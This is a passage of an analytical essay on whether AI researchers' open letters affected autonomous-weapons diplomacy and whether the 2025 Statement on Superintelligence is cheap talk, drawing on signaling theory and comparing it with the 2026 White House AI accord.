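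The signatories raised the backlash only as a possibility. In an Ipsos poll that campaigners commissioned in 2020, 61 per cent of respondents across 28 countries opposed the weapons. But public anger at AI has mostly been about jobs, copyright, children's safety and the electricity that data centres use. When the accidental American strike on a girls' school in Iran brought scrutiny of AI in targeting, politicians asked for limits on military AI, not on AI in medicine or education. Among AI companies' staff, the protests at Google came closest to what the signatories feared, and they too were about military contracts.

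## Did the letters change what governments did?

The letters brought autonomous weapons to the attention of a much larger public, and the European Parliament cited them. But there is no good evidence that they changed the policy of the United States, Russia or any other state able to block a treaty. Governments were already discussing these weapons when the 2015 letter appeared, so not everything that followed can be credited to the letters.

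### What was already under way

A small group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to warn about armed robots. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on 23 April 2013, according to Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"* (2013). Evan Ackerman, a robotics editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argued against a ban about a week after the Human Rights Watch report came out, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*.

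Stuart Russell joined the campaign against autonomous weapons because Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013. He recalled in *Issues in Science and Technology* that he suggested starting with a professional code forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill. Campaign members wrote in *Scientific American*'s "Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction" that by August 2015 the campaign had 54 member organisations in 25 countries and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had held two expert meetings.

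When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the 2015 letter, it noted that the CCW parties were due to decide that November whether to continue and deepen their talks. They agreed to one more week of informal meetings, much like the ones they had already held, so the letter may not have had a large immediate effect. In December 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts. The letter may have helped, but a formal group is a fairly ordinary next step in continuing talks.

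The founders' letter came too late to influence that decision. Its signatories timed it for 21 August 2017, the day the new group was due to meet for the first time. That meeting had been cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions.

### Headlines, a witness and a film

The 2015 letter clearly drew wide press coverage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) contains a Human Rights Watch intern's list of 1,821 articles in about 40 languages, including 152 in Russian and 123 in Chinese. The total somewhat overstates the attention because many of the articles were versions of the same news agency stories, and a few were about Stephen Hawking answering questions on Reddit, published before the letter came out.

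Even so, much of the coverage quoted the campaign, and the Financial Times supported a ban. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, wrote in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that the weapons had drawn wide media attention, particularly since the letter, but he dated their rise on the UN's agenda to 2013.

Scientists also spoke to governments directly. Russell addressed the Geneva meeting in April 2015, three months before the letter, so the letter did not lead to his invitation. Some arms-control experts were saying that autonomous weapons could be 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. He doubted that moral arguments alone would sway the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could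 hold a million of them, making a weapon of mass destruction affordable to anyone.

The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the presentation, but the Americans and the British did not. Russell suspects they wanted to keep their military superiority. He and his colleagues launched the letter partly because they had concluded that presentations would not win the argument.

Russell next made a film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), with the production company Space Digital and money from the Future of Life Institute. In it, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an audience, and unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva that November and soon had millions of views online. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

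The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. But a Turkish manufacturer had revealed its Kargu drone earlier that year.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, criticised the film on different grounds. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, or that defenders would find no answer to them. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues wrote a reply, which Scharre welcomed and answered in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Newspapers gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator with stills from the film when illustrating the subject, but no government is known to have changed its position because of the film. Russell wrote in 2022 that policy advocacy, public outreach and expert consensus had "all yielded little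 progress so far".

### Traces in official documents

The clearest official sign of the letters' influence is a European Parliament resolution of September 2018, which called for negotiations on a ban and listed the 2015 letter, the founders' letter and the 2018 pledge among the documents the Parliament had considered. In 2021 the European Union barred its defence fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, a rule the Parliament had wanted. The restriction is modest, because member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

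The European Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in February 2014, 17 months before the open letter, in a resolution about armed drones. In 2013, the parties in Germany's governing coalition had promised to work for a ban. In these cases the letters gave politicians another reason for a position they already held.

Two later letters allow a rough comparison. In November 2017, AI researchers in Canada and Australia asked their prime ministers to support a ban. Two years later, the Canadian government told its foreign minister to advance international efforts towards one, while Australia continued to argue that a ban was unnecessary. Canada may have responded to its researchers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it did not lead a treaty effort as it had on landmines. Since both governments received similar appeals from similar groups, their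 different policies probably had more to do with the governments themselves than with the letters.

Britain turned down another joint letter. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, quotes the government's answer that a binding instrument would be "counterproductive" if it hampered technology that could help armies comply with humanitarian law.

The eleven guiding principles that governments agreed on in Geneva in 2018 and 2019 do not mention the letters. Diplomats, particularly from the global South, have often credited the campaign with influencing the talks. The letters may deserve some of that credit, because campaigners used them, but there is no way to tell how much.

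Russell also mentions two unexpected allies. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, said in 2016 that delegating decisions to kill was "fundamentally wrong". General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, told Congress in 2017 that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of taking life. Neither man is known to have said that a letter persuaded him, and the United States continued to oppose a treaty.

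### Counting the supporters

The number of states that campaigners count on their side has grown a great deal since 2018, but the campaigners have changed what they count.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2018 meeting | 22 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| End of the April 2018 meeting | 26 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Spring 2022 | 30 | A treaty banning autonomous weapons |
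| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the Geneva draft |
| September 2026 | 76 | Negotiating on the basis of the Geneva draft |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) announced that Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had brought its list of states supporting a ban to 26, though China supported only a ban on use. The 2022 figure comes from Russell, and the counts of states ready to negotiate come from Automated Decision Research. The last figure comes from Stop Killer Robots, and Reuters, in a report in The Express Tribune, also put support at around 100.

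Some of the increase from 26 to 98 states reflects a milder demand than a ban, because a state can favour a legally binding instrument that allows most autonomous weapons under certain conditions, as the two-tier approach does. A vote for one of the General Assembly's resolutions commits a state to even less.

The timing is also weak evidence for the letters' influence. By 2022, four years after the pledge, only four more states had joined the list of those wanting a ban. The list grew faster later, when diplomats had a draft to support, the Assembly had taken up the subject, and the war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do. The letters could have had a delayed effect, but these later events explain the growth more directly.

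### Ackerman's case against a ban

The day after the letter's release, Ackerman argued against it in IEEE Spectrum. Long extracts from his article survive in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* and Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*.

He thought a ban could not work, because the technology is cheap and companies would keep improving it for delivery drones and other civilian uses. He thought a small commercial quadcopter might already be as advanced as a military one. Since armed robots would exist anyway, he wanted engineers to make them ethical. A robot could check whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at someone or has fired it. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which he thought would be worth having even if they were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers. He suggested that people were obliged to develop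 armed robots if they could reduce casualties.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine within a week. Ackerman had assumed that whoever owned the robots would program them to obey the laws of war. The three thought it was inconsistent to believe both that trained soldiers break those laws so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would never order their robots to break the laws.

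As evidence that a ban could work, Walsh told Communications of the ACM that no arms company in the world sold blinding lasers because they were banned. That doesn't fully answer Ackerman, since a hobbyist can convert a delivery drone much more easily than build a blinding laser. But a treaty could still stop companies from making autonomous weapons by the million, and the signatories feared mass production most.

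In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that he was not averse to a ban but thought it premature while research might still show that robots could spare civilians.

The reply addressed the danger of an arms race better than Ackerman's article did, but it did not change the debate among governments, where the United States continued to argue for autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds.

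### What the scholars found

Scholars have mostly studied the wider campaign, and none has isolated the effect of the letters. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge came closest in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which reviewed six years of activism and drew on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. He treated AI researchers partly as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want the same policy. Such communities tend to succeed when the issue is new and uncertain and when they have access to decision-makers, act early and are more united than their opponents.

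Belfield judged that AI researchers met these conditions fairly well. He concluded that they had put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda" but had not won a ban or stopped military research. He also foresaw that their position would be weakened because nobody could produce figures on the weapons' harm until armies used them. In his second line of analysis, on researchers' bargaining power as employees, he found more success, mainly at Google.

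In his first conclusion, he credits the researchers with helping to persuade arms-control organisations to adopt the issue and helping to start the UN talks. Both happened before July 2015, so the letters could not have caused either.

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, studied that earlier stage. She used surveys, focus groups and maps of the links between organisations to find out why campaigners take up some causes and neglect others. She found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and that campaigners may neglect a serious problem until one of these organisations adopts it. Academics had been warning about autonomous weapons for years, but the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch, the important gatekeeper in this case, took it up in 2012. On this account, the most important decision came more than two years before the letter.

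Matthijs Maas examined the history of nuclear arms control in a 2019 article on whether governments could control military AI. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised experts can bring about agreements, as American and Soviet specialists helped to do before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But Belfield cites him among those who doubted that AI researchers were united enough to do the same. Maas also warned that complex military AI would remain prone to accidents that a human supervisor could not reliably prevent, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on meaningful human control.

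Around 2020 Elvira Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how campaigners described the weapon, whom they recruited and where they sought a treaty. They thought the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. "Killer robots" was memorable but sounded futuristic. The argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers would weaken as the machines improved. Autonomy is also hard to ban as a category because engineers can add it to almost any weapon. They recommended arguing from human dignity, demanding a duty of human control instead of a ban, and pressing for majority votes in the CCW.

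Russell agrees with Rosert and Sauer that the early focus on accidents was a mistake, but he expected moral arguments to have little effect on the governments that mattered. Later events give his doubts some support. The Geneva draft came to include a duty of human judgement and control, much as Rosert and Sauer had suggested, but Russia still refused to negotiate binding rules.

More recent work has not settled this question. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) draws on the experience of several campaigns, six non-governmental organisations and a think tank to advise campaigners on messages, partners and tactics in difficult times, but it does not test which tactics changed a government's policy.

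### Why the same forum banned blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Russia, China and the United States have all since joined the protocol. No letter from thousands of researchers preceded the laser ban, so if scientists' support were decisive, a ban on autonomous weapons should have been easier to get.

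Sweden and Switzerland began to push for the ban in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It mostly tried to persuade officials privately that blinding soldiers for life was cruel and served no purpose. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using the weapons and became one of the protocol's main supporters.

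It also secured a narrow text. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind, which governments hardly wanted. Armies may still use the lasers governments did want, which measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

Landmines help to separate the possible explanations, because the CCW parties considered them at about the same time and could agree only on restrictions.

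| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1996 | Autonomous weapons, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High, in most armies' view | High and rising |
| Easy to define? | Yes, by the injury they are designed to cause | Yes | No |
| In service | Hardly any | Very many | Few at first, more by 2026 |
| Public support from scientists | Small groups of experts | Mainly doctors and aid workers | Thousands of AI researchers |
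| Result in the CCW | Ban | Restrictions | No binding rules |

Of the features in the table, only low military value sets the lasers apart from both landmines and autonomous weapons. A clear definition was not enough, since everyone knew what a landmine was and the parties still could not agree to ban it. Acting early was not enough either, since the major powers would not negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2015, when few armies had ones that hunted people or vehicles.

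Three cases are too few to prove this, and the features are not independent, because armies buy few of the weapons they consider useless. Low military value also did not make the ban on blinding lasers automatic. Walsh noted in The Conversation that China and the United States had both developed these lasers before the ban, so some officers must have seen a use for them. But military value explains the different results much better than the number of scientists who signed a letter.

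A weapon's military value is partly a matter of opinion, and scientists can sometimes change that opinion. Russell's favourite precedent is a letter that American biologists and chemists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966, warning that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security, and a treaty followed. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. Russell made much the same argument about autonomous weapons, but American officials did not accept it.

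In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered a treaty that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell compared the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. He thought such a treaty would be better than nothing, but worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

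A treaty of that kind would have required the major powers to give up much less than a general ban would. Since then, the war in Ukraine has made small, cheap drones some of an army's most useful weapons, so even that compromise would probably be harder to reach now.

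## Does this record show that statements on superintelligence are cheap talk?

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without consequence, so sincere and insincere people can both make it. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is cheap talk for most of its signatories, because it calls for a prohibition without committing them to anything in their own work. Signing would apparently have had consequences for the heads of the leading AI companies, who reportedly had not signed at launch. The weapons record gives good reason to doubt that the Statement will influence a government that expects to gain from superintelligence. The record is weaker evidence about a government that comes to see superintelligence as a danger to whoever builds it, because autonomous drones never posed that danger to their builders.

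### What the 2025 Statement asks for

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The Statement's one-sentence demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It does not specify who decides when these conditions are met. One online commenter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them.

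The signatories don't agree on how strong the demand is. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says that experts want to ban superintelligence and that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to build it. That figure comes from an FLI poll in which 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development, so it presumably counts the undecided as opponents. A better measure of opposition is the 64 per cent in the same poll who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

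The Statement has gained signatures quickly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recorded 32,214 soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000. The Statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. Neither of the last two figures is dated, so they may differ because they come from different months. Even 71,390 is twice the number the 2015 letter had collected by May 2026.

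Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak had each signed at least one of the weapons documents before they signed the Statement. Beatrice Fihn, whose organisation works for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also signed the Statement. According to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a newsletter item reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse, the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign, although Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, did. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, probably the two best-known business figures to sign the 2018 pledge, therefore did not sign the Statement.

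In form, the Statement resembles the 2015 letter much more than the 2018 pledge. An engineer at a company that is trying to build superintelligence could sign it and keep working there without breaking a promise.

### What makes a signal costly

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer might learn which applicants are productive when all of them claim to be. In his model, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but each unit costs the first kind 1 and the second kind 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of studying, the less productive worker would be left with 0.5 and the more productive worker with 1.25. Either would get 1 without studying, so only the more productive worker studies. Employers can therefore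 infer productivity from education, because education costs less productive workers more.

The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable. One is to sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which uses up money whatever happens next. The other is to tie his hands with a public commitment, which carries no penalty if he keeps it but leads voters to punish him if he backs down. Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because retreating from a public commitment is hard.

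The 2018 pledge was an attempt to tie hands, but it had no monitor or penalty, so it lacked the audience that, in Fearon's account, punishes a broken commitment. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was far better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the pledge, because the company knew before its final answer that it could lose a great deal by refusing. Signatories of the 2025 Statement spend nothing and make no promise that they could break.

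Cheap talk can still inform a listener if both sides want roughly the same outcome, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A passenger loses nothing by shouting that the bridge is out, but the driver brakes anyway because both want to avoid a crash. The signatories of the 2015 letter were speaking to governments that wanted something different from them, a military advantage, and those governments therefore had less reason to listen.

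### A firm that means to break its promise

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that signing a pledge like the 2018 one brings a firm publicity and recruits worth 10. A sincere firm keeps the pledge and risks nothing, while an insincere firm intends to break it and loses 50 if someone catches and punishes it.

| Chance of punishment | Expected cost to the insincere firm | Gain from signing, after that cost | Does it sign? |
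|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | +5 | Yes |
| 50% | 25 | −15 | No |

The insincere firm changes its mind at 20 per cent, where the expected cost equals the benefit. What an observer should conclude from a signature follows from Bayes' rule:

P(sincere, given a signature) = P(signature, given sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(signature)

Suppose the observer initially believes that 30 per cent of firms are sincere, and that every sincere firm signs. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, every insincere firm signs too, so the probability that a signatory is sincere is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7), which is still 30 per cent, and the observer has learned nothing. If the chance is 50 per cent, no insincere firm signs, so the probability is 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 100 per cent.

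Real firms behave less predictably. If a fifth of the insincere ones misjudge the risk and sign even when it is 50 per cent, a signature raises the observer's estimate that a firm is sincere only to about 68 per cent. A signature can even lower the estimate, because careful firms may hesitate to make a promise that a future owner or government could force them to break. If only 60 per cent of sincere firms sign while all the insincere ones do, the estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 20.

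Most firms that signed the 2018 pledge would probably have risked little by breaking it. Much military work is secret, and a company accused of breaking the pledge can usually dispute what "support" means. Observers could therefore learn little from the signatures about who would refuse a weapons contract.

The punishment of 50 never applies to the 2025 Statement, because it contains no promise. Its signatories have only the immediate drawbacks of signing to consider. A retired admiral or an actor has almost nothing to lose, but a chief executive who has told investors that his company is building superintelligence would have to explain why he wants governments to forbid it.

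The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 helps to show the difference. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and thezvi lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis among its signatories. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the lack of detail was much of its appeal, because the text avoided any concrete action that could limit the companies' options. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, defended its brevity by saying that people might object to small details in a longer text.

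These executives might well have signed the 2025 Statement too if it had carried as few downsides for them. Their absence suggests that calling for a prohibition had downsides for them, or that they disagreed with it, and an outsider can't tell which. Either way, who did not sign is more informative than most of the signatures. A signature from an employee of one of these companies is also more informative than one from someone outside the industry, since the employee has something to lose.

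### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can make a damaging case from the weapons record. FLI backed the 2015 letter, the 2018 pledge and the 2025 Statement. Each was a short text with eminent signatories, several of whom signed more than one. Eleven years after the 2015 letter, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and armies are building them. Two prominent signatories, Hassabis and Musk, made a promise about their own conduct, which is more than the Statement asks of anyone, but their companies have since moved towards military work.

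Musk's record on AI in general is similar. In March 2023 he signed another FLI letter, calling for all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He launched xAI the same year. The letter did not forbid him to found a company, but anyone judging his intentions by his signature would not have expected it.

Russell and Tegmark have both complained about the lack of progress on autonomous weapons, but they evidently don't conclude that public statements are useless, since Russell signed the one on superintelligence and Tegmark helped to launch it. A sceptic who cites their complaints still has to argue for that conclusion.

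Critics of the Statement itself have mostly objected to the policy. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive. According to thezvi, Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because without global coordination someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and an organisation strong enough to stop everyone would have almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the Statement as a letter to stop AI altogether. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the proposed ban potentially dangerous and the attempt to halt technological progress futile.

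The Statement is cheap talk because, as Ball points out, it names a goal without saying what would have to be given up to reach it. He is less convincing when he treats a world authority as the only alternative to building superintelligence. One reply in the same debate was that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are incomplete examples of this.

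If Thezvi is right, a failed letter can also leave its cause worse off than silence would have. He signed the 2025 Statement but regrets having welcomed the 2023 call for a pause. He thinks the call weakened the extinction statement published two months later, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

### The defenders' case

The Statement's declared aim is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A widely shared opinion becomes common knowledge only when people also know that others share it. Ten officials may each privately think a project is reckless but keep quiet because each assumes the other nine would laugh at him. Each of them can learn from a public list that others agree, and that the others now know this too. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement on these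 grounds, arguing that people first establish that they care about something and can then work out specific plans.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, offered some evidence that companies take public opinion seriously. He remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public" on highly capable AI, or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. This is one man's memory of office conversation, but it fits the companies' interests. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and political figures from both left and right. That breadth may reassure politicians who fear looking eccentric more than additional signatures from computer scientists would.

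Tegmark answered the complaint about missing details with the example of child labour. He said campaigners were right to call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Ball is right, but Tegmark was arguing only that people can demand a ban before its terms are defined.

Defenders can also say that norms take decades, though this is an awkward defence of the Statement. Alexander compared the Statement to early calls for the abolition of slavery, and Ball conceded that the analogy made some sense. British campaigners founded their main society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, 46 years later. By that standard, eleven years without a weapons treaty is not a failure. But Hardin writes in the press release that leading experts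 expect superintelligence in less than ten years, and if they are right, a norm that took 46 years would come too late.

The weapons campaign also achieved much of what Alexander hopes for. By 2026 every diplomat in Geneva knew that a large majority of states wanted binding rules, and knew that the others knew it, but Russia still refused to negotiate. Common knowledge helps people who would act if they were sure others would too, but it does little to sway a government that understands the majority's view and doesn't share it.

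Many signatories of the 2018 pledge also seem to have kept it, which makes pledges slightly more credible. It doesn't make the Statement more credible, because its signatories didn't promise to do anything.

### Is superintelligence like a drone?

The analogy is weakest on the number of possible builders. Dozens of armies and eventually some criminals could make a drone that finds its own target, but the most capable AI models need enormous data centres. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies building these models are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on this infrastructure. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to reach perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments, which favours the Statement. But this advantage could shrink as engineers learn to train strong models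 with less computing power, and a small number of governments was enough to block the weapons treaty.

Verification also looks somewhat easier than it is for drones. Inspectors could find a large data centre, count its chips and measure the electricity it uses. They would have more trouble learning what the chips were doing, because the same building can run chatbots and train new models. They also couldn't measure whether a new model would turn out to be superintelligent. On balance, the easier verification helps the Statement, so long as the rule applies to the amount of computing and not the result.

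Military value, however, is a strong reason to expect superintelligence to be harder to restrict than blinding lasers, which mostly lacked it. A controllable superintelligence would be useful to an army for nearly everything, from breaking codes to designing weapons. Unlike an exploding drone, it would also be worth a fortune in peacetime. In September 2026, President Trump described AI development as a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no second place. The two countries had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he explained his reluctance to go further by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

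Both prohibitions would benefit from a clear definition, but neither has one that settles the hard cases. The Geneva group needed more than a decade to define a lethal autonomous weapon. The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most", which is much less demanding. A worse difficulty is that a prohibition on superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it, whereas an army can test a finished drone. Thezvi reads the Statement as forbidding any act with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Laboratories would disagree about that chance for every large project, and Ball said he did not understand how existing research could proceed. The lack of a finished system to test counts against the Statement, although governments could set a threshold of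 computing power and accept that it is crude.

The last difference is that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten its builder too. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who signed the Statement, argued that neither the United States nor China wins by building something it can't control. An autonomous drone, by contrast, mostly endangers the people it targets, so a selfish government does best when it has such drones and its enemies don't.

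Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a government that kept control of it and minus 1,000 to one that lost control. If nobody else is about to build it, building it makes sense only if the chance of losing control is below about 9 per cent. A government acting purely out of self-interest would therefore build it if it thought the chance was 2 per cent, but stop if it thought the chance was 20 per cent. Expert opinion about that chance could change its decision, even if the experts gave up nothing to express it. Crawford and Sobel described this situation, in which speaker and listener want the same thing. The campaigners against autonomous weapons had a harder task, because they had to persuade governments to give up something that worked.

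But if another country is going to build superintelligence regardless, a government can't escape the danger by abstaining, and it may decide that it would rather build it first. For both to stop, each must believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that the other will stop too. Common knowledge is therefore more useful here than it was in Geneva, though it has to reach the two or three governments that matter.

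Believing that a technology is dangerous doesn't always stop a company from building it either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while laying out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. So the shared danger is the best reason to expect a different outcome from the one in Geneva, but that expectation depends on beliefs that governments may not hold and on trust that they mostly lack.

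### Promises with dates

The companies that reportedly stayed away from the 2025 Statement did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes the accord a useful comparison. Trump published it on 29 September 2026. Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for their companies. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, and the accord has nothing to do with a prohibition.

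*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control agreed to by companies that train the most advanced models. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and so is an independent outside auditor. A board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws may follow.

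It had no dates at first. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

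The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lacked the auditors but had a sensible end point, as companies intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour. Commitments that named particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the company's best at the time.

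| Document | What signatories promise to do | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Nothing | Nobody | No end stated |
| 2018 pledge | Take no part in lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody | No end stated |
| 2023 commitments | Test models, among other steps | Outside testers, for the models | When regulation replaces them |
| 2025 Statement | Nothing | Nobody | The prohibition could end after scientific consensus and public buy-in |
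| 2026 accord | Set up controls and hire an auditor, by fixed dates | An auditor hired by each company | No end stated; laws may follow |

The accord is better designed than the 2018 pledge in one important way, because compliance is easier to judge. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a given day, while people can argue for years about whether DeepMind "supported" a weapon. But the company hires the auditor and the reports go to its own board, so it could meet every deadline with an auditor who has a narrow brief and no completion date.

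A good chance of being caught also doesn't make up for a weak penalty. In the illustrative example, the insincere firm gained 10 by signing. If it were certain to be caught but lost only 5 from the embarrassment, it would still sign. The White House could impose a heavier penalty, as Anthropic discovered when it refused the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted that dispute, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. But Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the technology, so the companies may reasonably doubt that he would punish a missed audit.

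The promises are also easy to keep. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already committed to them. In Spence's terms, an employer can't learn much from a diploma that everyone already has. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

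The 2025 Statement calls for a large sacrifice from the companies but binds nobody, while the accord binds them, at least morally, to things that require little sacrifice. A statement that bound the companies to a large sacrifice might have the head of each laboratory promise to stop training above a named amount of computing power until an outside auditor, chosen by someone else, had approved the next step. Far fewer people could sign such a statement, and they would have much more to lose by signing.
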